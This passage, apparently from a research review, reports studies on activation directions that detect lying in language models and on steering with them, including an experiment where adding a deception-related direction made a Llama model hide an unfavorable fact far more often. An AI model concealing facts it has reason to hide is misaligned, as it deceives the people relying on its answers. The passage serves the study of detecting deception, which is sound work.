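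The direction that best detects a behavior is often not the best one for changing the output, as in Sadeghi and Becker's steering tests. Bajwa and Poesio found this for all three behaviors they studied, and the best layer for steering could be well before the best layer for detection.

Al Zami and colleagues compared two directions that detected lies about equally well on new data from Llama, with AUROCs of 0.977 for the role-play direction and 0.971 for an ordinary probe. They added each direction to the activations while the model answered questions about an unfavorable fact that it had a reason to hide. Adding the role-play direction cut the rate at which the model disclosed the fact from 48 to 20 percent. Adding the probe's direction lowered it by 9 percentage points, which was not clearly different from zero. The test had only 27 scenarios, and the role-play direction may have worked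 by making the model talk like a deceptive character.
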